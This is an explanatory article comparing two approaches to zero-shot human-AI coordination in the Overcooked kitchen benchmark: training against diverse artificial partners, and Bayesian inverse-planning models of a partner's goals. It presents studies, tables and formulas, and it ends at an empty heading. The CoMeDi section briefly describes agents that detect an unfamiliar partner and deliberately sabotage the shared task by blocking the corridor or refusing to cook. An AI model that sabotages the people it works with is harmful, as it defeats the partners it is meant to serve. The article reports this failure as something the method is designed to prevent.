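# Can training with diverse artificial partners replace explicit models of human mental states?

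## Two ways to cooperate with an unfamiliar person

Human-AI coordination is the study of how machines can work with people on a shared task. This is difficult largely because a household robot or a self-driving car will meet people its designers never observed, and it has to fit its actions to theirs quickly, often without talking. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to train the machine in advance with a large, varied set of artificial partners. The other is to give it an explicit model of what a person wants, believes or intends, and to update that model as the person acts. If the first approach could do everything the second does, designers could avoid the hard work of modelling minds.

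*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes how a person and a machine can fail to coordinate when they cook together in a small kitchen and cannot talk. One pot holds finished soup and another is not yet full. The layout makes the person quicker at filling pots and the machine quicker at serving, so the best plan is for the person to fetch an onion and the machine to fetch a plate. Instead, the person goes for a plate. A machine that assumes an ideal partner predicts that the person will turn round, so it keeps heading for a plate too. Both are now trying to serve the same soup, and nobody is filling the other pot.

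### The Overcooked kitchen

The scene comes from a test environment that Carroll and colleagues built after the video game *Overcooked*. Two players move around a kitchen grid. At each timestep a player steps in one of four directions, waits, or uses an "interact" action whose effect depends on the tile in front. The players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, put the soup on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense. They try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. Both players see the whole kitchen.

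There are five standard layouts. *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others, as in the scene above. *Coordination Ring* is a loop that both cooks must travel without blocking each other. *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In *Counter Circuit*, the efficient but non-obvious strategy is to pass onions across a counter rather than carry them around it.

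More than 700 papers on cooperation with unfamiliar partners have used this kitchen, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), so its quirks have shaped the field. Two other kitchens have similar names, but scores can't be compared across the three. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) restricts how far each cook can see and adds recipes that cooks can see only from some positions. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a kitchen where players chop tomatoes and lettuce and assemble a salad, and it measures how fast the team finishes one dish.

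### Self-play and conventions

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The usual way to learn a policy for a game is self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, which raises the question of why it should fail at tasks in a kitchen.

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to compare the effects of human mistakes in competition and cooperation. In the competitive game, the machine plans for the worst case and expects a payoff of 3. The human makes a mistake, and the machine gets 7. In the cooperative game, the machine relies on the human to make the best move and expects 8. The human picks the other branch, and both get 1, the lowest payoff available. The machine benefits from an opponent's mistake, but a partner's mistake hurts the whole team, and hurts it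 more if the machine did not allow for it.

Even two players who make no mistakes can fail to cooperate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a game with ten identical levers, in which two players each pull one and score a point only if they pick the same one. A pair that practises together will settle on one lever and score every time, but a stranger has no reason to prefer that lever and will match it only one time in ten. The pair's choice is a convention, as is driving on the left. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it.

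Agents also form conventions in the kitchen tasks. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents in Coordination Ring expected to move in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the job, and rarely allowed for both. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller example in Counter Circuit. They placed separately trained agents below a pot, each holding an onion and facing left. Some favoured stepping left, and others favoured moving up to the pot.

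The standard test for this weakness is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The gap between an agent's score with its own copy and its cross-play score shows how much it depends on habits that only the copy shares. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout and paired them all. They then repeated the training, but started every practice game from situations that had come up in games between mismatched agents instead of from the usual position. The agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on anything with the others.

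| Layout | Score with own copy | Cross-play score | Cross-play score after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The last column weakens the case for treating success in Overcooked as a sign of understanding one's partner. Most of the failure in Forced Coordination, and much of it in the other two difficult layouts, disappeared once the agents had seen more unusual situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents had failed mostly because they were in unfamiliar situations, rather than because they followed clashing conventions. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where the score with a copy rose to 269. Still, an agent can evidently do well in much of this benchmark by learning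 to handle a wide range of situations, without working out anything about its partner.

This changes when some information is hidden. In one OvercookedV2 layout, only one cook can see which recipe the team must make, and the other has to find out from signals or by watching. Self-play agents scored 154 there with copies of themselves and minus 55 with unfamiliar partners (wrong deliveries can lose points). Varying the starting situations raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to minus 17.

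The skill being tested is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without further training. Hu and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for a setting in which several designers agree on a learning method, train their agents separately and then pair them up. Every partner in that setting has prepared for strangers. People have not prepared in this way, and most later work uses the wider sense. The term rules out only retraining, so an agent may still adjust during a game by remembering what its partner has done.

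Cross-play is easy to run, which explains its popularity, and for some purposes it is a fair test. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether its results would hold up if separate teams had written the training code. For one method in one card game, agents from different versions of the code scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. Cross-play is a weaker guide to how agents will do with people, because agents that share a blind spot will still work well together. The Asymmetric Advantages row shows no gap, yet self-play agents in Carroll and colleagues' study used only the top pot in that kitchen and stood waiting there while their human partners filled the bottom one. The comparison is loose, since the two teams trained their agents separately.

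The same caution applies to the best current results. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had frontier language models write policies as computer code, test them and revise them. These programs have the highest cross-play scores on all six OvercookedV2 layouts in the comparison. In the hidden-recipe layout just described, independently written programs from GPT-6 Astra scored 137 together, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 46. Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers, and they warn against reading their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

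### The two approaches

Carroll and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by suggesting early forms of both routes. One was to add models of human players to the pool of training partners. The other was to keep several such models and choose the most likely one during play.

The population approach creates a set of artificial partners, called a partner population, and trains an agent to play a best response to them. A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or, as here, on average across the population. Strouse and colleagues (2021) introduced one version, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It fills the population with self-play agents and their earlier, less skilled selves. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, hope that a diverse enough population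 will cover most of what people do, so that a real person no longer looks abnormal to the agent. The agent is not told its partners' goals. If knowing them helps to raise the score, the network may learn to infer them from a partner's behaviour and hold them in memory. But training may also produce something simpler. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that a single policy fitted to all partners can settle into a fixed style that is tolerable with all of them but ideal with few.

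The explicit approach starts from theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them. Wang and colleagues build it into their salad-making agents. Each agent assigns a probability to each possible way of dividing the jobs among the cooks. After every move, it updates these probabilities based on how sensible the moves would be under each division, a method called inverse planning. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, are calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose a cook wants either a plate or an onion, and the agent starts by treating the two as equally likely. Suppose a cook who wants a plate steps towards the plates four times in five, while a cook who wants an onion does so one time in five. One step towards the plates raises the probability that the cook wants a plate to 80 percent, and a second raises it to about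 94 percent. Cognitive scientists have used the same kind of model to describe how people interpret one another's actions.

An explicit model, as the term is used here, contains a named variable that stands for a goal, a belief or an intention, and a stated rule for updating it. A model can be explicit and still inaccurate, for example if it names the wrong goals. Some systems have named variables that a person can read, but the rule that connects behaviour to belief is in learned weights. Ni and colleagues train a network to output a probability for each of several intentions that the designers have named, such as picking up an onion. *MindZero* (2026) describes a language model that produces candidate goals and beliefs with their probabilities, because the full Bayesian calculation can take too much computing.

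Some evidence suggests that training alone could be enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against a wide mix of opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The agents learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game, without any mechanism built for that purpose. However, this game is very different from working with a person in a kitchen. Explicit predictions of a partner may also be easy to replace because they may add little. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) reports that teams of language-model agents in simulated physical tasks benefited from sharing information about what each partner was doing, but that adding explicit predictions of the partner brought no reliable further gain.

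### Unknown habits and unknown goals

Arguments about the two approaches often conflate two situations. In one, both partners know their shared goal, and each is unsure only about the other's habits. In the standard Overcooked kitchen, for example, everyone wants soup delivered, but who will fetch what, and by which route, is unknown. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' salad kitchen, where agents infer only which jobs their partners intend to do within a recipe that every cook already has.

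In the other situation, only the person knows the goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a building task in which the person has a target that the robot isn't shown. The robot keeps a probability for each candidate target and revises it as the person places or removes pieces, confirms a guess or sends a message. Theorists call the general form of this problem an assistance game.

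A population-trained agent learns to maximise a reward, the game's score. In the soup kitchen, the partner also wants a high score, but when a partner wants something else, the training can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, in a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained to maximise the score all make onion soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trained only with them plays correctly by the game's rules but is useless as an assistant, because it spoils the tomato soup its human partner is trying to make.

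The remedy proposed there is to add partners who prefer tomatoes to the training population. This is sensible, but a designer has to anticipate that preference, just as someone has to list the candidate goals for an explicit model. Experiments in which every cook wants the same soup cannot show how well either kind of anticipation works. The hidden recipes of OvercookedV2 are an intermediate case, because one cook knows something the other needs but the game still rewards both for the same dish.

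### Four senses of "substitute"

Whether training with diverse partners can replace an explicit model depends on what the replacement has to match. The obvious measure is team performance, meaning that a human-machine pair should achieve as much with one kind of agent as with the other. Tests with real people are the most important evidence for this. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people and Zhang and colleagues 73, but both studies compared learned agents with other learned agents. A high score in such a study shows that training works, but not whether an explicit model would have done better with the same people.

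The two methods also need different resources. Strouse and colleagues' method uses simulated games instead of recordings of human play. Wang and colleagues' agents need no training partners, but a designer has to break the recipe into jobs, and the agents plan afresh during the game. A fair comparison has to include human data, simulated experience, computing and the designer's labour, and who provides each.

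The two approaches also differ in legibility, meaning how easily a person can find and correct the machine's estimate of what its partner is doing. With an explicit model, a person can look up the probability of "plate" and change it. A trained network may contain the same information, but a researcher has to search for it, and the network may not use it to choose its actions.

Finally, the failures should be no worse. An agent that loses a few seconds in every game may score the same on average as one that blocks the corridor in one game out of ten, but few people would be indifferent between them. How often an agent fails matters, and so does whether the person can tell what went wrong and recover. The people who met the stubborn agents in Coordination Ring did recover, but only by getting out of the way.

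## Training against a population of artificial partners

In the population approach, a designer first makes a set of artificial partners, then trains one agent to play well with all of them. Researchers have put most of their effort into the partners, because an agent is unlikely to cope with behaviour unlike anything in its training.

### Making the partners and training the agent

Partners usually learn by self-play. The designer then freezes them, so their networks no longer change. To train the agent, a program repeatedly picks a frozen partner at random, runs a game, and adjusts the agent's network to make actions that led to a high score more likely, until the score stops rising. If the partners kept learning too, they and the agent could settle on a private convention, as self-play agents do. But people adapt to the agent as well, and frozen partners give it no practice with that.

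Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the aim of this training as a formula:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

Here K is the number of partners, π_k is the policy of partner k, and J(π, π_k) is the expected score when an agent with policy π plays with that partner. The best policy, π*, has the highest average score across the K partners. No term in the formula represents a partner's goals or beliefs, though many of these agents have a memory of the game so far and can act differently with different partners.

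An agent can have a high average score across its partners and still fail completely with one of them. Suppose one agent scores 100 with nine partners and 0 with a tenth, for an average of 90, while another scores 85 with all ten. Training to maximise the average would favour the first agent. Zhao and colleagues therefore pick a partner more often if the agent does badly with it. At the extreme, the agent would always train with its hardest partner, and training would raise its lowest score instead of its average.

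The same researchers prove that if some partner in the population behaves almost exactly like a given person, the agent's score with that person cannot fall far below its score with that partner. This is a reason to expect the training to carry over to people, but a designer who knows nothing about the person can't check whether the population contains such a partner. The methods for generating partners are different guesses about how to include one.

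### Human recordings and Fictitious Co-Play

Carroll and colleagues took the most direct approach and built a training partner that copied people. They recorded pairs of people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They used half of the games to train the partner, a network that predicted which action a person would take in each situation. This technique is called behaviour cloning. They trained a second model on the other half to stand in for people in simulated tests. The agent started in self-play and gradually switched to practising with the cloned partner, so its population of partners had only one member.

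In their study with 60 people, each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the cloned partner scored significantly higher overall than a self-play agent. It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. It also beat an agent from a population whose members had learned together, with copies of the best agents periodically replacing the worst. Strouse and colleagues explain that such a population helps so little because agents that share a score and learn together tend to end up playing the same way, so a large population isn't necessarily varied.

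Carroll and colleagues also gave a human model to a planner, a program that works out its best moves in advance. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but it got stuck in loops when it used the model made from the other half of the games. The learned agent, which had trained with the same imperfect model, performed much better.

They raised another possible explanation for their main result. The cloned partner behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may have benefited from seeing more situations, whether or not those situations were typical of people. They thought this unlikely, partly because the co-trained population had not helped, but they could not rule it out.

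Strouse and colleagues did not use the recordings in Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and can lead each agent to different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half of its final score, and at the end of training. This gave them 96 partners with a range of skill, without any training beyond the original 32 runs.

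To find out which kind of variety mattered, the team trained other versions of the agent without the less skilled partners. One version trained with only the 32 fully trained agents. Another also trained with only fully trained agents, but these differed in the size of their networks and in whether they had a memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game in simulation.

| Test partner | All three skill levels | Fully trained only | Fully trained, varied networks |
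|---|---|---|---|
| Model cloned from human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled partners cut the score with the human model by more than half, while reducing the number of training runs lowered it far less. With all three skill levels, the score was 8.4 deliveries with four runs, 10.6 with 32, and 10.8 with 128. So most of the benefit came from partners who were bad at the game, and much less from having many experts with different habits. One possible reason is that poor partners often stand still, as the people in the later study did most of the time, while fully trained partners rarely do.

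That study recruited 114 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a changing sequence of agents, and earned ten cents for every soup. After every two games, participants stated which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained through self-play (t = 12.3), with a co-trained population (t = 8.2) or with a cloned human (t = 7.8). The t statistic divides a difference by its margin of uncertainty, and values above about 2 are usually considered significant.

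People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but by a smaller margin. Their preference for it over the agent trained with a cloned human was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). In a kitchen with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

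The result is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people in these kitchens without any recordings of them. It is weaker evidence that recordings are of little use, because Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to make the rival agent's training partner.

### Other ways to make partners differ

Random seeds leave variety to chance, so later methods are designed to produce it. The simplest approach is to reward variety, as Zhao and colleagues do in Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP). MEP gives partners a bonus based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible actions. It averages the action probabilities of all the partners in a given situation and calculates the entropy of that average. The entropy is zero if every partner always steps left, and higher if half always step left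 and half always step up. A partner therefore gets a larger bonus for an action that the population as a whole seldom takes.

However, this measure is just as high when the partners are identical and each chooses at random between left and up with equal probability. Zhao and colleagues report that in Counter Circuit, the entropy of their populations rose from 0.99 without a bonus to 1.79 with the two largest bonuses. Six equally likely actions would also give 1.79, so the partners' behavior, averaged together, was almost random. Some randomness may be useful, given how much Fictitious Co-Play gained from unskilled partners, but it is not the same as a range of strategies.

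Even so, when paired with a model cloned from human play, MEP outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, using five training runs for its partners instead of ten. It also had the highest average score with real people, roughly equal to that of two people playing together. This second comparison is less secure because Zhao and colleagues took some of the competing scores from an earlier study by Carroll and colleagues.

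Another method, TrajeDi (short for "trajectory diversity"), compares whole games instead of single actions. It rewards a population when the sequences of situations and actions that its members produce are easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues point out that the calculation has to reweight entire games by how likely each partner was to play them, which can make the training signal extremely noisy. Teiletche and colleagues object to the measure itself, because two partners' games can look different even when an agent needs the same response to both. For example, two cooks can walk different routes while both do nothing but carry onions.

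One way to measure diversity is to test whether the partners can work together. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) build a population one member at a time, training each new member to score well with a copy of itself but badly with earlier members. If two partners cannot cooperate, they presumably follow different conventions. But an agent can also score badly with others by learning to recognise when its partner is not a copy of itself and then sabotaging the task. In a cooking game, for example, it can block the corridor or refuse to cook. Such an agent is useless as a training partner, because nothing its partner does can earn points.

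Their method, CoMeDi, counters this with what they call mixed play. A game begins with a mixture of moves from play with a copy and play with another agent. The new member then finishes the game with its copy and has to score well from wherever it finds itself. It can no longer take an unusual situation as a sign that it has a stranger to sabotage. In full, new member n learns to maximise

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi') + \beta\, J_M(\pi_n, \pi')$$

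where π' is the earlier member it works with best, J_M is the score in mixed play, and α and β set the weight of the last two terms. The first term rewards competence, the second rewards incompatibility and the third rewards good faith.

All the partners described so far have the same goal, a high score. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, varies the goal. It gives each partner a private reward, which is a weighted sum of events in the game. A high weight on tomatoes produces the cook who insists on tomato soup, and a negative weight on handling plates would produce one who leaves the serving to others. Agents trained this way outscored the alternatives in tests with models that imitate humans, scripted partners and real people. A weighted sum is a limited way to describe a preference, though. To represent a cook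 who wants plates only when the soup is nearly ready, the designer has to list picking up a plate at that point as a separate event.

A generative model can create partners that nobody has trained individually. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GAMMA, a method that trains a network to compress a recorded game into a short list of numbers that captures a player's style, and to reproduce the player's actions from that list. Choosing new numbers yields a new partner, often with a style between those in the recordings. The recordings can come from people or from artificial agents, so GAMMA can extend a small set of human games or an existing population of artificial partners.

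Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA with 80 people. They report that agents trained with its partners cooperated better with people than agents from earlier methods did.

In PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues released in October 2026, a language model proposes descriptions of many styles of play, such as an "onion-to-pot master". It selects the most plausible ones and turns each into a short program. A second model, which can interpret images, reviews the program's play to check whether it behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections. The finished programs become the frozen partners.

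PopGen changed the division of labour between its agent and the agent's partner. Its agent put onions in the pot 2.7 times per game on average, and also started the cooking, collected the soup and served it. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trained for comparison never put in an onion. Nearly all of its training partners had concentrated on fetching onions, so it had learned to leave that job to them. When a partner didn't fetch onions either, the team scored nothing. An agent trained on a population learns to do whatever that population neglects, which helps only if new partners neglect the same things.

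Variety among the programs helped too. Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with between one and eight distinct partners. Every agent trained with one or two failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the lowest scores rose sharply. In the main comparison, PopGen averaged 31 with its worst partner in the kitchen, against 11 for CoMeDi and zero for Fictitious Co-Play. However, the spread across PopGen's five training runs was larger than that average, so a designer could not count on any one run to produce a good agent.

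No people took part in these tests. The test partners were hand-written programs, each with its own recognisable behaviour, so they resembled PopGen's training partners more than they resembled the neural networks in the rival populations, which probably helped PopGen. More variety also does not always help. In another experiment, a population selected for both quality and diversity produced an agent that coordinated worse.

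### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

The methods above normally train a separate agent for each kitchen. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many layouts. They thought the agent might then need more general ways of coordinating, and that even self-play might become adequate. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their program takes the walls of a standard kitchen, scatters onions, plates, pots and serving counters around them, and sometimes rotates the result. It ensures that the cooks can reach what they need. It can generate about 10^17 kitchens, and the researchers excluded the five standard ones from training.

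A single agent then practised in these kitchens only with a copy of itself. In the earlier notation, training maximised the average of J(π, π) over kitchens, whereas the population approach maximises the average of J(π, π_k) over partners. But a habit such as always walking clockwise is of little use if the pot is somewhere new in every game. Jha and colleagues argue that an agent trained in one kitchen learns sequences like moving to the third square from the left and interacting, while an agent trained in varied kitchens has to learn the structure of the task.

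Eighty people took part, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The new agents scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, although the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested and the new agents had never seen it. The new agents also collided with people less than any other agent in the study.

One method, E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), scored higher than the agents trained on varied kitchens. It is also a form of self-play, but it makes the partner's actions partly random and adds a network to predict what the partner will do. People still preferred the agents trained on varied kitchens, rating them more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents lost points by getting out of people's way, which would mean the score penalised something people liked.

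These results count against the idea that diverse partners are what makes an agent a good teammate. The two best-scoring approaches in the study, E3T and training on varied kitchens, did not use a population. Part of an agent's apparent skill with different partners may be skill at handling different situations, which would fit earlier evidence. Gessler and colleagues closed much of the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar partners just by varying the starting situations, and Fictitious Co-Play depended heavily on clumsy partners, which lead an agent into situations that experts avoid.

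Jha and colleagues also tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens by training E3T across the kitchens. In the five standard kitchens, the average score between separately trained agents fell from 131 to 28. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning when both the kitchen and the partner are unpredictable, and suspect that a larger network and longer training would help. The result shows that simply combining the two kinds of variety isn't enough, but it doesn't show that partner variety is harmful.

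### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues successfully combined varied partners with varied kitchens in November 2026, using a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained partners by self-play, as before, but each one practised across the generated kitchens. Six of these partners, each saved early, midway and late in training, formed the population. They then trained the final agent to maximise its average score across random pairings of a frozen partner and a kitchen. Training again excluded the five standard kitchens.

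The other addition was next-state prediction. The agent's network condenses what it has seen in the game into a list of numbers. One part of the network uses this list to choose an action, and another uses the list and the chosen action to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step. Training penalises wrong predictions as well as low scores. Since the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the network can predict it well only by anticipating the partner. Nobody tells the network what the partner wants. The prediction isn't used to choose the action, but learning to make it shapes the list that the action-choosing part receives.

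In a simple game where two agents must stand on the same goal out of two, this agent scored about twice as much as one trained by Jha and colleagues' method when both the partner and the goal positions were new. The self-play agents had still formed conventions despite the varied positions. But in a similar game where the two agents must reach different goals, Jha and colleagues had found that self-play with varied positions came within about 2.5 percent of perfect play with unfamiliar partners. Varying the surroundings evidently breaks some conventions but not others.

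Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 participants, aged 19 to 72, through Prolific for the human study. They randomly assigned each participant to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each participant played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six types of agent, in random order. The competing methods were Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, Jha and colleagues' method, and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. After each game, participants rated their partner on a five-point scale.

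Across the two kitchens, Cross-Environment Co-Play had a significantly higher average return (total score per game) than every competitor. Participants also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. So it scored higher without being unpleasant to work with, which E3T may not have managed. The result is more impressive because four of the five competitors had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in.

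Zhang and colleagues generated another 100 layouts that no agent had seen and paired separately trained agents of the same type in them. Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE all failed, while the two methods that had trained on varied kitchens still worked, and Cross-Environment Co-Play did best. Jha and colleagues had found the same with their own set of 100 layouts, on which Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. Failing in new kitchens would disqualify a household robot. But it is weak evidence about whether the agents understood their partners, because an agent that cannot make soup in a new kitchen cannot show what it knows about the other cook.

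The reason Cross-Environment Co-Play did so well with people is less clear. Unlike Jha and colleagues' method, it trains with a population of partners and predicts the next state, and participants never played with a version that had only one of these features. In simulation, removing the prediction clearly lowered scores when separately trained agents played together, so varied partners cannot account for all of the method's success.

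Zhang and colleagues measured how much partners' choices differed in the same situation, after discounting each partner's own randomness. By this measure, Cross-Environment Co-Play had the least varied partners, even though it produced the best teammate. They scored 0.30 on average over the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Cross-Environment Co-Play's partners may have differed in more useful ways, or the varied kitchens and the prediction may have mattered more than the partners did.

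The comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored Jha and colleagues' agents when playing with people in the same two kitchens. E3T also trains a network to anticipate its partner. The study therefore does not show whether Cross-Environment Co-Play would beat a method that predicts its partner but trains without a population of partners.

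## Inferring a partner's intentions with Bayesian theory of mind

E3T and Cross-Environment Co-Play both learn to anticipate a partner, but neither has a variable for the partner's goal. Inverse planning starts with that variable. In the earlier example of a cook who wanted either a plate or an onion, the probability of each step was given, but a full model has to calculate it.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring a person's goal to vision. The visual system has to work back from an image to the scene that produced it, and an observer has to work back from actions to the goal that produced them. Many goals could explain the same few actions, so the observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and how people pursue them.

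### A prior, a planner and Bayes' rule

Baker and colleagues write the calculation as

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The left side is the posterior, and the last term is the prior, which is how likely each goal was before the person moved. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every goal on the list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

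The remaining term, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would have acted that way. An observer could estimate it from many recordings, but these might not help much in a new kitchen. Inverse planning computes it using a planner, a program that finds good routes to each goal, so it can make predictions in places where no one has been recorded.

In Baker and colleagues' mazes, each step costs 1 (a diagonal step costs a little more) until the person reaches the goal. The value of an action is the total cost of reaching the goal that way, with a minus sign. Someone who always chose the best action would follow the shortest path. To allow for people who sometimes don't, the model uses a formula called the softmax:

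$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s to a person with goal g, and the sum is over all available actions. Beta is the rationality parameter. When beta is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it rises, the person chooses the best action more reliably.

Studies of infants give some support to the assumption that people act efficiently. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months watched a simple shape take an efficient route to a goal. When the obstacles changed, the infants expected the shape to take the most efficient route again.

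### A cook between the tomatoes and the lettuce

Suppose a cook stands in a corridor with tomatoes at the left end and lettuce at the right, and can step only left or right. If the cook wants a tomato, stepping right wastes two moves, one to go the wrong way and one to come back, so stepping left is worth 2 more than stepping right. The reverse is true if the cook wants lettuce.

With beta = 1, a cook who wants a tomato is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to step left as right. This cook steps left with probability 88 percent, and a cook who wants lettuce does so with probability 12 percent. If the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely, one step left makes the odds about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the tomato. A second step left multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1. A step right would cancel the effect of one step left.

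With beta = 0.1, the same first step gives odds of only 1.2 to 1, and the cook would have to take ten steps left to reach the odds that one step gave before. An observer will be too confident if it sets beta too high and slow to learn if it sets beta too low.

The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose the observer initially thought lettuce three times as likely as the tomato. With beta = 1, one step to the left changes the odds to about 2.5 to 1 for the tomato. With beta = 0.1, lettuce is still favored by about 2.5 to 1 after the same step. If both ingredients were at the left end, steps to the left would not help the observer distinguish between them, no matter how many there were.

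The observer can also use the posterior to predict the next action, by averaging that action's probability under each goal, with more weight on the likelier goals. After one step left, with beta = 1 and no initial preference, the chance of another step left is 79 percent. A partner can use this prediction to decide whether to keep out of the way.

### Tests against human judgement

Baker and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions by showing them a dot moving through a maze and telling them it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people watched aliens head for one of three marked places, often around a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Partway through, the animation paused and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated the alien's likely goals at an earlier point. In the third,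 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal from various starting points and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new one.

The researchers compared four models. The first assumed that the alien had a single fixed goal, the second that its goal could change along the way, and the third that it could make a stop on the way to its final goal. The fourth was a simple rule that used only the alien's latest move and picked whatever it had moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match.

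| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each column matches people very closely, but no model is the best in all three. The model that did well at identifying goals did poorly at predicting routes, because it treated a regular detour as a change of goal. The best-fitting value of beta also varied, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. So Bayes' rule carries over from task to task, but the list of goals and the value of beta may need to be set again for each one.

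The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, but it failed in a few cases that the researchers had designed to reveal its weakness. In one, an alien walked around the wall instead of taking a gap that was a short cut to place B. Its latest steps then pointed equally towards A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The rule doesn't take the earlier path into account, so it rated the two about equal.

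These experiments test people as observers. The researchers drew the aliens' paths, so the high correlations show that the models' conclusions closely match people's, not that the models or the participants would be right about a real person's goals.

### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

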